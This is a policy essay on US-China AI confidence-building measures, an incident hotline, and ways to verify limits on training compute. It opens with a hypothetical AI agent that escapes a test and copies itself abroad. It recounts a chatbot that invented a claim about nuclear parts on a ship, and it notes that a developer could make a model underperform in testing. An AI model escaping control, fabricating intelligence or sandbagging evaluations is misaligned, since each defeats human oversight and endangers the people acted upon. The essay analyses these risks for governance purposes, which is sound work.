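The American and Chinese governments have left much unsettled, as a hypothetical case shows. An American company discovers that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has escaped from a test and copied itself onto servers in Shanghai.

1. The company has to tell its own government. It may prefer to fix the problem quietly.
2. Someone in Washington has to judge whether the incident is serious enough for an alert.
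3. An American official has to contact a Chinese one who is on duty and has authority to reply.
4. The American has to decide how much to reveal about the model and how it escaped.
5. The Chinese side has to do something with the warning, such as shutting the servers down, and perhaps report back.

The 1988 missile launch agreement settles nearly all of this in advance. For AI, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent leads on the American side, but the Treasury does not command the armed forces or the AI companies. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, observed in September that no Chinese office had clearly taken responsibility for China's side of the channel.

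The threshold for sending an alert is harder to settle than the staffing. Huxiu cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If every case triggered an alert, officials would soon stop reading them. But if each government decides for itself which cases are serious, it can classify an embarrassing one as minor. Huxiu reports that the main disagreement is over what counts as serious. The American proposal covered serious threats to national security, and Beijing does not want Washington alone to define them.

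*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out a Chinese agenda for the November talks. It cited a person involved in the negotiations who blamed the missing details on lack of time. The article proposed that the two sides define major risks and severe loss of control, then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also proposed consequences for a state that fails to report. That would change the nature of the arrangement, because a government can punish a failure to report only if it can discover incidents the other side did not disclose.

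### The cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, two days before the talks in New York, CNN reported a near miss between the American military and a Chinese cargo ship. Huxiu's retelling dates it to spring 2026, during the American conflict with Iran, although the article's summary gives September 2025. An intelligence analyst in the American special operations command was using an AI chatbot to analyse information on the ship, which was sailing in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran.

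Officers believed the claim, which the chatbot had made up. Aircraft took off, special forces assembled and the boarding operation began. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and concluded that the intelligence did not hold up, and the military called the operation off. The details remain uncertain because CNN's account relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson professed to know nothing.

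Huxiu's headline says the near miss led to the incident channel, but the article acknowledges that neither government has connected the two and infers the link from the dates. The dates are weak evidence, because two days is a short time to prepare a diplomatic proposal and, if CNN's account is right, some American officials knew about the operation long before CNN did. The near miss may have influenced the talks, but nobody has shown that it did.

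It is still a good test of the proposed measures, and the channel would have been of little use before the boarding. The officers thought they had intelligence about a smuggler, so they saw no AI incident to report. If they had called Beijing to ask about the cargo, a denial would have proved nothing, and a guilty crew would have had time to throw the parts overboard.

The channel would have been much more useful after a boarding. American troops would have been on a Chinese ship, having found nothing, and Beijing would have had to guess whether this was a mistake or the start of a blockade. A prompt admission, with some explanation of how the mistake happened, could have helped, as Johnson's message about the carrier aircraft did in 1967. Beijing might not have believed it, since blaming the software is an easy excuse for a raid that finds nothing. It would have been more believable from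 an office that had already reported smaller failures.

A rule requiring human involvement, which is how Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement, would have changed nothing, because people already asked the question, accepted the answer, and ordered the aircraft into the air. A more specific rule could have worked if it required an analyst who had no part in an AI-assisted report to check its claims against the original evidence before any force acted on it. The senior analyst did something like this, but only after the operation had begun.

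Information sharing would have helped indirectly at best. Horowitz and Scharre wanted militaries to be open about testing, and an organisation that has to describe its tests has a reason to run them. Reporting the near miss to China afterwards might have helped the Chinese military avoid the same error, but it would also have revealed which American command relied on chatbots, what information it gave them and how it tracked Chinese ships. The Pentagon was unwilling to discuss the case even with an American news channel.

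So the most useful measure is one the United States could adopt without China. It has good reason to do so, because it gains nothing by raiding the wrong ship. If China adopted the same rule, both countries would be safer, though neither could see whether the other followed it.

### Where the naval comparison breaks down

Supporters of an AI incidents agreement usually compare it to INCSEA. The comparison works best for the machines that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind. A crewless patrol boat and a destroyer can detect each other, both navies can record the encounter, and each vessel belongs to a government that the other side can question. Even then, the destroyer's captain can't tell whether a sudden turn was an order, a programmed response or a fault. Markings would show that the boat was autonomous but not why it turned. If both sides' machines react within a second, a complaint at the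 annual review comes much too late, so the software would need to contain the rules from the start.

Most other AI incidents lack the features that made INCSEA work. Violations at sea happen in front of the other side, which can then complain, so INCSEA did not depend on either side reporting its own violations. But in the cargo ship case, the Chinese crew apparently had no idea that anything had happened. A government that receives no alerts therefore can't tell whether its rival has had no incidents or has hidden them.

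Warner and Gorshkov also represented the navies whose crews had to obey the rules, whereas private companies build and run most of the important AI models and hold the records of what went wrong. Shoker and colleagues therefore expected AI companies to have to carry out many of the measures themselves. That can work for system cards, but a channel between governments can pass on only what a company has already told officials, unless the law gives officials another way to find out.

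It may also be unclear who is responsible for an AI incident, whereas a navy captain complaining about a low pass could read the markings on the aircraft. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so a criminal in a third country could run a Chinese model on rented American servers and attack a hospital in Europe. Bessent complained after Shenzhen about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. The developer may know nothing about such an attack, and the victim may at first be unable to tell whether it came from a criminal, a foreign intelligence service, or an AI agent that has escaped its owner's control.

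These differences are a reason not to rely on the channel to learn what a rival wants to hide. They matter less when a government wants to give a warning, as it would if an escaped agent threatened both countries, or when the effects are already public and the other side needs a quick explanation.

### A habit of contact

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* for regular contact before there is anything urgent to discuss. They see unsettled definitions as a reason to start talking, since officials will write better ones after working through a few minor cases. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, similarly told the Associated Press that working-level contact could make stability between the two countries more durable than a friendship between their leaders.

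The older measures partly support this. INCSEA's annual reviews continued through the tensions of the early 1980s. If an American duty officer had exchanged routine messages with a named Chinese counterpart every week before the EP-3 crisis, the officer would at least have known whom to call.

But practice can't help if one side decides not to answer, and an AI office in Beijing could stop responding on orders, as the Chinese military has. Keeping the channel outside the military might protect it a little, but it now depends on officials who mainly handle trade, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

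The two governments could test the channel at little expense by sending a message every week and rehearsing an invented incident twice a year, such as an escaped agent or a mistaken boarding. The rehearsals could use the table-top exercises that the 2023 workshop recommended, which reveal no secrets because the incident is fictional. The governments would learn how long a reply takes, whether the person on duty can make a decision and where their ideas of a serious incident differ.

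## Verifying limits on AI

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 works only if each government chooses to report. A limit on AI development would need evidence that doesn't depend on that choice. Daley offers a demanding test case in which the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set amount of computation unless it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. Training produces a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

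Under this rule, either country could still build a more powerful model, but not without announcing it. Daley thinks rivals might accept this if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected a decisive lead would have no reason to warn its rival.

### The rule in numbers

Proposed thresholds vary enormously. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development. Four of them name an amount of computation above which they would ban a run, from 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If the chips manage 40 per cent of that in training, a run would reach each threshold in roughly this time:

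| Threshold | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job of checking such a rule into four questions:

- Did the operator of the chips do the work it declared?
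- Does that work comply with the rule?
- Did the known chips do anything else?
- Does the operator have chips that nobody has declared?

One proposal uses six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer would cover all four questions, so a flaw in one need not ruin the rest. But a cheat only has to get past the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration and a 40 per cent chance of finding hidden chips, a cheat would do better to hide chips, and the chance of detection would be 40 per cent.

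### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Each government would register where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors would visit the data centres, check the identity numbers on a random sample of chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. New START's inspectors similarly checked numbered missiles against a database. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 factories make them.

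Tracking the chips already sold is harder. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably belong to known companies too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million could be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate project limited to the largest sites, Epoch AI identified buildings that held 15 per cent of the chips.

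*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) looks to nuclear safeguards and the financial industry for ideas for checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Such checks would help a country find the chips it has exported. A treaty register would go further by requiring each rival to open its records to the other.

Satellites can help find hidden data centres, but only large ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One with 1,000 H100s needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every AI data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a state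 actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a hidden data centre, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

How well inspectors can enforce a limit therefore depends on the threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁵ operations in a month but would need eight years to pass 10²⁷. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of enforcing the higher limit but a poor chance of enforcing the lower one against a determined state. Even the higher limit becomes harder to enforce as developers learn to spread one run over several distant sites, because each site can be smaller.

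### Accounting for the work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator has to show that they aren't doing a forbidden run, which it can do by accounting for their time. At the speeds assumed above, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁵ would use about 8 per cent of the total. The operator would need to prove what the chips were doing for at least 92 per cent of the year. With 100,000 H100s, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to judge whether repeated calculations explained the difference.

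Re-running samples of the work would check whether the declarations are true:

1. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings it used.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. A separate data centre, which both sides trust, starts from one saved copy and repeats the training up to the next.
4. If the result closely matches the operator's copy, the declaration passes. Only the verdict leaves the building.

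Inspectors can learn a lot about a whole run by repeating a small fraction of it this way. But the method needs more research, because results rarely match exactly even when everyone is honest, and an operator might be able to fake records that pass a simple comparison. The trusted data centre is probably the bigger obstacle. China would have to believe that chips designed in America weren't copying its models, and the United States would have the same worry about chips from China.

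### Power and network evidence

Sensors avoid some of these problems because they sit outside the chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because each cycle ends with a weight update, which draws less power.

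They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three but not from that one. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, which a state could probably tolerate.

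Putting a sensor on every chip would be a large undertaking. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether one meter on a whole site's power supply could detect training instead. Chips that train a model together alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way.

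In small-scale tests, that disguise increased the computation needed to train a model equally well by 93 to 267 per cent, which would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. A day's delay in detection hardly matters for a run that long, but it matters more when 100,000 chips could pass the same threshold in three days, because a warning is much less useful once a state has trained and copied the model.

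These results are encouraging, but they come from a computer model of a data centre, and real sites may be messier. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. Even at the assumed rate of 0.1 per cent per site per day, inspectors watching 500 sites would get a false alarm about every two days.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart suggested a different way to use power readings. Inspectors would briefly see an operator's code, record the power pattern of its permitted work, and afterwards check only that the pattern stayed the same. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one chip with 23 hours of recordings. The detector was trained only on permitted work, but it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce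 about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for many chips changing at once.

Kimpson found that if an operator tampers with the original recording, the monitor can later fail to detect training and give no sign that anything is wrong. He didn't test an operator who adjusts the disguise to suit the detector.

Power readings are most useful at a site that is supposed to run only finished models. They show that training is under way but not how large the run is, so it is hard to use them to distinguish a small permitted run from part of a large forbidden one.

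Inspecting a site's network can help verify limits on the size of training runs. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas a finished model can answer text questions with far fewer. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could confirm the wiring by sight, without reading any code. However, the slow links might also prevent a site from producing images or video, and better ways of training over slow links would weaken the limit.

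*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a data centre. The device would send inspectors only a hash of each message. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the message but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original messages inside a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however much traffic there was.

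Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the wires, but it wouldn't directly detect the work or help at a site that inspectors don't know about.

### Records from the chips, and from people

Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, could in principle make the chip sign a log of every program it runs. Baker and colleagues think this would give a clearer view than any other method. Some of the technology exists, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used a version of it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to run safety tests without either side seeing the other's secrets.

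Such features mostly protect customers from ordinary thieves. A treaty would need them to withstand a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart. Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in its own security hardware and that of its competitor AMD. Designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones treaties most need, including meters inside the chip and proof of what the chip was used to train, are still in research and development.

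Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new hardware. A frontier project employs hundreds of specialists, and inspectors could interview some of them in a neutral country. If, for example, 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. In practice, their choices are unlikely to be independent, because a state that planned to cheat would pick loyal staff, and all of them would fear the same police.

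Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each method:

| Method | Lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Under 1 year | Undeclared sites |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Under 1 year | Frightened or loyal staff |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Improved training over slow links |
| Power patterns of permitted work | Under 2 years | Inspectors must first see code |
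| Secure processor added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Both sides must trust the processor |
| Re-running samples | 1 to 5 years | Both sides must trust a data centre |
| New chips with built-in checks | 2 to 5 years | Replacing the old chips |

The researchers had low confidence in most of these figures and called their own assumptions very optimistic. They assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The estimates date from November 2024, and the longer ones won't have shortened much since then unless somebody has funded the work. Neither report estimates the cost of a whole system. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on registers, inspectors and interviews, which give inspectors more access to secrets than the later technology might.

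### What a compute limit can't settle

A model's ability depends on more than compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later, well below every ban threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten list. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find ever smaller sites.

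Rivals could also try to limit AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a limit. But algorithms take up very little space, and a researcher can leave a building with an idea even if no one could take a chip out unseen.

Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run without crossing the threshold. They can train it further on a particular skill, which takes much less computation, or let it work on each problem for longer. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold back a capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

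Inspectors cannot tell what a model is for from the compute used to train it. The same amount of compute could produce a model that designs medicines, plans cyber attacks or does both. Inspectors could learn something about the finished model's abilities by testing it under secure conditions, but a developer might arrange for it to underperform. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, while AI has no comparable test that shows harmful behaviour in advance.

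A count of operations measures an input to capability and gives no direct evidence of intention. If China declared a training run of 10²⁷ operations, American officials would still have to guess how capable the model would be and what Beijing meant to do with it.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that better instruments may not make agreement easier, because they can feed the loop between fear of spying and demands for access. Under a limit on training runs, it would work like this:

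1. To check a training run, monitors need to know about a site's chips, wiring and workload. The same information can reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and which sites do secret work. The inspected state fears spying and restricts access.
2. With less access, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Legislators, officials and intelligence agencies use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
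4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

A false alarm could easily start the loop. Suppose an American meter wrongly indicates undeclared training at a Chinese site that also does military work. China could clear itself by showing inspectors the code, but that would expose the military work. If it refuses, it will look guilty, as Iraq did, and critics in Washington will say that one meter per site was never enough.

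Daley thinks AI speeds up the loop, because software that can find a hidden training run in power records can also work out how often a laboratory starts new experiments. The inspected state has to consider what better software might find in the same records years later. Progress in algorithms also gives sceptics a new reason to say the threshold is out of date.

Under his main remedy, which he calls filterability, monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they saw wouldn't be enough. He would also have both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating the equipment must withstand, and have independent teams test it. Opponents would then find it harder to treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement had failed.

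There is some evidence that filtering can work. Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator can watch the line that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else reaches the inspectors. In the power tests, Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well with only one in 256 of the measurements, and Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole site. Such coarse readings probably contain fewer secrets, but neither team measured what a spy could still learn from them.

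The evidence that verification could expose secrets is more direct. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of models and even their weights. Others have recovered users' text from traces of how a model processed it. Several of the most promising checks also need sensitive access at some stage. Inspectors have to see code to record a power pattern, and the trusted data centre has to receive the model itself. Daley hopes only to slow the loop. He admits that nobody has shown that filtering would hold up against a hostile state, and that it can't control what intelligence agencies learn by combining treaty data with other sources.

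Negotiators would also have to want to filter the information that verification produces. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead have a joint technical body pass everything it receives or produces, including inspection results and monitoring data, to the American and Chinese governments for their own assessments. That would help each government catch the other cheating, but it would also give information useful for spying to the agencies that the inspected state most fears.

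Daley suggests that scientists start joint tests before governments fix their positions, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban, but in short cycles rather than over decades. Unofficial groups could begin now. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, as has Kimpson, so Chinese and American researchers could examine the same data for signs of training and for secrets it shouldn't contain.

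## Which approach suits which uncertainty about AI

Whether a hotline or a chip register is more useful to a government depends on what that government doesn't know about its rival. Four hypothetical situations, again involving Arden and Borva, illustrate this.

| Situation | What a government doesn't know | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent from Arden damages Borva's power grid | Whether Arden meant it to | Intention |
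| Arden suspects Borva of a secret training run | What Borva has or will soon have | Capability |
| Both would slow down, but each doubts the other | Whether the other would hold back too | Mainly intention |
| Arden believes a lead would be decisive and lasting | What a lead is worth, and what the leader would do with it | Intention, and the technology itself |

### Damage that looks like an attack

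An AI agent cuts off power to two of Borva's cities, and investigators trace it to servers in Arden. Arden's government may have ordered an attack, a company may have lost control of its agent, or a foreign criminal may have rented the servers. Borva can already see the damage, so it mainly needs to know whether Arden intended it.

A hotline call would help if Arden offered more than a denial, since an attacker would also deny responsibility. But an attacker probably wouldn't hand over the agent's access keys and help Borva's engineers shut it down. Arden could do both within hours if officials have agreed on a procedure beforehand. Verifying training limits is much less useful here because it doesn't cover what one agent did on one night. At best, records kept for inspectors might later help establish who was running the agent.

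An unexplained accident can end restraint that both sides want. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives the example of Britain and Germany, which at first bombed only military targets in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A call from Berlin to explain the error might not have helped, because the two countries were already at war. In peacetime, Arden has a better chance of being believed.

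Neither approach works if both sides' machines react before officials can talk. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls this a flash war, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and warns that hotlines may be too slow to stop one. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even without an agreement, Arden and Borva could each reduce the danger of a flash war by requiring a human decision before their systems retaliate.

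### A suspected training run

Arden estimates that Borva has AI chips equivalent to a million H100s, and Borva's declared work accounts for 90 per cent of them. At the speeds assumed earlier, the other 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

Brundage suggests that rivals give each other notice of major model releases. Similar notices of training runs would narrow Arden's search, since it could set aside the runs Borva had announced. But the notices wouldn't reveal a run that Borva was hiding.

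Verification addresses this uncertainty directly. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the chips, the remaining 10,000 would take more than nine months to complete the same run. Brundage calls the unexplained part "dark compute" and wants to reduce it to an acceptable level rather than to zero. Arden still might not know about every chip, including any that a Borvan company rents in a third country. Even if Arden found the run, it could not establish through inspectors or a hotline what Borva wanted the model for.

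Partial evidence is still valuable because a false suspicion can be dangerous. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that a decision to attack depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to win the race might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres.

### Two governments that would both slow down

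Arden and Borva are in a Stag Hunt if each would slow down provided the other did. In the earlier example, Arden had to be two-thirds sure that Borva would hold back before doing so itself. Talks that raised its confidence from 40 to 55 per cent would not change its decision, but talks that raised it from 60 to 75 per cent would. CBMs are therefore most useful when the two governments are already close to restraint. Talks can also settle what counts as slowing down, and Lamberth and Scharre find that simple rules make it easier for adversaries to coordinate.

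Verification could take Arden past the threshold without improving its opinion of Borva. How good the verification has to be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their paper for the collection that a deal is possible only if no state could keep an advantage secret for long, or gain too much from it quickly. If a month of secret training would improve Borva's model only slightly, monthly checks might be enough. Vaynman's account of hedging and risking suggests that governments that trust each other as little as Washington and Beijing do would want intensive monitoring from the start.

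Neither approach can restrain a third country that hasn't signed. During the Cold War, most limits needed the consent of only two governments, but an AI slowdown may need agreement from more as the technology spreads.

### A lead that looks decisive

If Arden is ahead of its rival, Borva, and believes that whoever builds a certain model first will dominate permanently, better information about Borva won't persuade it to stop, because its belief is a guess about the technology. Borva, meanwhile, fears what Arden would do with its dominance.

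A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a war during the race but would not slow the race. Verification would have to be almost perfect, because one successful violation could decide the race. Borva might also learn through verification that it was about to lose, which would make a preventive attack more tempting. Mueller suggests that the leading side could reassure its rival by sharing technology, or even by leaving its own AI sites open to attack, though he admits that this conflicts with protecting the sites.

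Arden cannot use either approach to find out whether its belief is correct. James Fearon, another political scientist in the collection, thinks the belief is probably wrong if the rival has nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, Arden would have to destroy all of them at once, in an operation it could never fully test. If Borva had 100 weapons and Arden had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be about 37 per cent. Borva could also add decoys, move its launchers at random or smuggle bombs into Arden.

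Fearon has a strong argument against the idea that AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. It is less reassuring about economic dominance, and he takes no position on AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Leaders may also never accept the argument, so Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, although companies seeking investment have good reason to oversell it.

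### When more information makes a race more dangerous

Rivals usually learn more about each other from CBMs and verification. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a formal model to show that this added information can backfire.

In the model, two states race to build a powerful but dangerous technology. Each has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. When the winner uses the technology, it works with probability s and the winner gets 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves both states with 0. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much the state minds losing.

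Luck also affects who wins. The chance that the first state wins is

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chances of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

If the states know each other's capabilities, their safety depends on the gap between them. The calculation is simplest in the extreme case, where the better performer always wins. The leader then sets its safety at the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, this gives:

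| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 100 per cent | None |
| 0.45 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.09 | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |

When the gap is 0.45, the laggard chooses a safety level of only 5 per cent. The leader can choose up to 50 per cent, but would lose the race if it chose more.

If capabilities are secret, each state knows only its own. A strong state is probably ahead, so it can be careful. A weak state cuts corners on safety to make up for a probable disadvantage, even if its rival is too far ahead to catch. Disclosure leads rivals to compete less if they find that they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to win if they find that they are close. In simulations with high enmity, disclosure is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

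Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and hurried to build them. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Accurate information might have prevented much of the rush. In the space race, information had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States was close behind and launched its own satellite four months later.

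These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, and the space race was less dangerous than most technology races. The model also leaves out agreements and doesn't let states choose what to disclose. In an extended version, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then invests less in safety because it gets only part of the benefit. AI is closer to this version, since companies that are behind also release models.

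### What to include in an AI data exchange

If the United States and China told each other how many AI chips they had and how well their best models performed, they would reveal their capabilities without limiting them, as disclosure does in the model. Whether this made the race safer would depend on how close the two countries were and how decisive they thought a lead would be. They might not know how close they were until they had exchanged the data.

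Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues for openness in the Perry World House collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long, uncertain period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's progress. She would prefer faster development that rivals can follow through published test results and the size and energy use of computing sites, without intrusive inspections. Such openness would help in a case like the missile race, but if both sides expected a small lead to be decisive, revealing that they were nearly level could do harm.

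Brundage thinks fast competition is itself the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new AI system, but two years earlier companies had sometimes held systems back for months. Better testing methods explain part of this change, but it looks a lot like the trade-off in the model.

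Vaynman and Volpe expect rough parity between the United States and China, with no lead large or lasting enough to be decisive. If both governments shared that view, comparing capabilities should be fairly safe. But if they were level and thought even a small lead would be decisive, publishing scores could spur a race, as Sputnik did.

The two governments could start with information that doesn't reveal which is ahead, such as incident reports, safety methods and the rules for giving an AI system control of a weapon. They should be more careful with technical details that would help the laggard catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models a similar race, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could remove that restraint.

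Detailed comparisons of the rivals' progress would probably be safer under a verified limit. If neither side could pull ahead by hurrying, learning that they were close would give them less reason to cut corners.

### Which measures should come first

The case for starting with CBMs is that governments can use them now. Lamberth and Scharre recommend regular talks about military AI with allies and competitors, to prepare for limits that may become possible later. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow created their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and wants governments to take equivalent steps for AI before a similar crisis. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 proposals and the 2023 workshop on foundation models rest on similar reasoning. Most of these measures also don't require either side to admit inspectors.

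The opposing argument is that verification should come first because weak measures give false comfort. Few people defend the strict version, which would mean refusing a hotline until inspectors were ready. Brundage comes closest. He argues that safety standards are insufficient without checks because a state can ignore them once it sees an advantage, and he cites the Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. But he also thinks the norm against biological weapons slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists.

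Promises that nobody can check risk giving false comfort. A military planner might rely on China's reported acceptance of human involvement in military decisions without knowing whether Chinese forces practise it. This risk is much smaller with a hotline, because a prompt answer about an accident shouldn't persuade anyone that the rival has no secret project.

Brundage proposes working on both in parallel. Governments would agree on basic safety and security standards, develop ways to check them, and reward compliance, for example with access to advanced chips. CBMs would help at the start and later supplement the more intrusive checks. Working in parallel avoids losing years of verification research while diplomats wait for relations to improve. But if Borva suspected that every hotline call would end in a demand for inspection, it might stop answering. Arden could reduce this risk by keeping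 the hotline separate from the verification talks.

The race model suggests an exception to starting with CBMs, because detailed comparisons of capability may not be safe without a limit in place. Hotlines and incident notices can still safely come before any limit.

### The case that arms control doesn't fit AI

Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI itself will fail. They place it in the dead zone, along with spacecraft, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is spreading through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors who examined a general-purpose AI model closely enough to verify its use might see the code and data behind weapons, factories and intelligence work.

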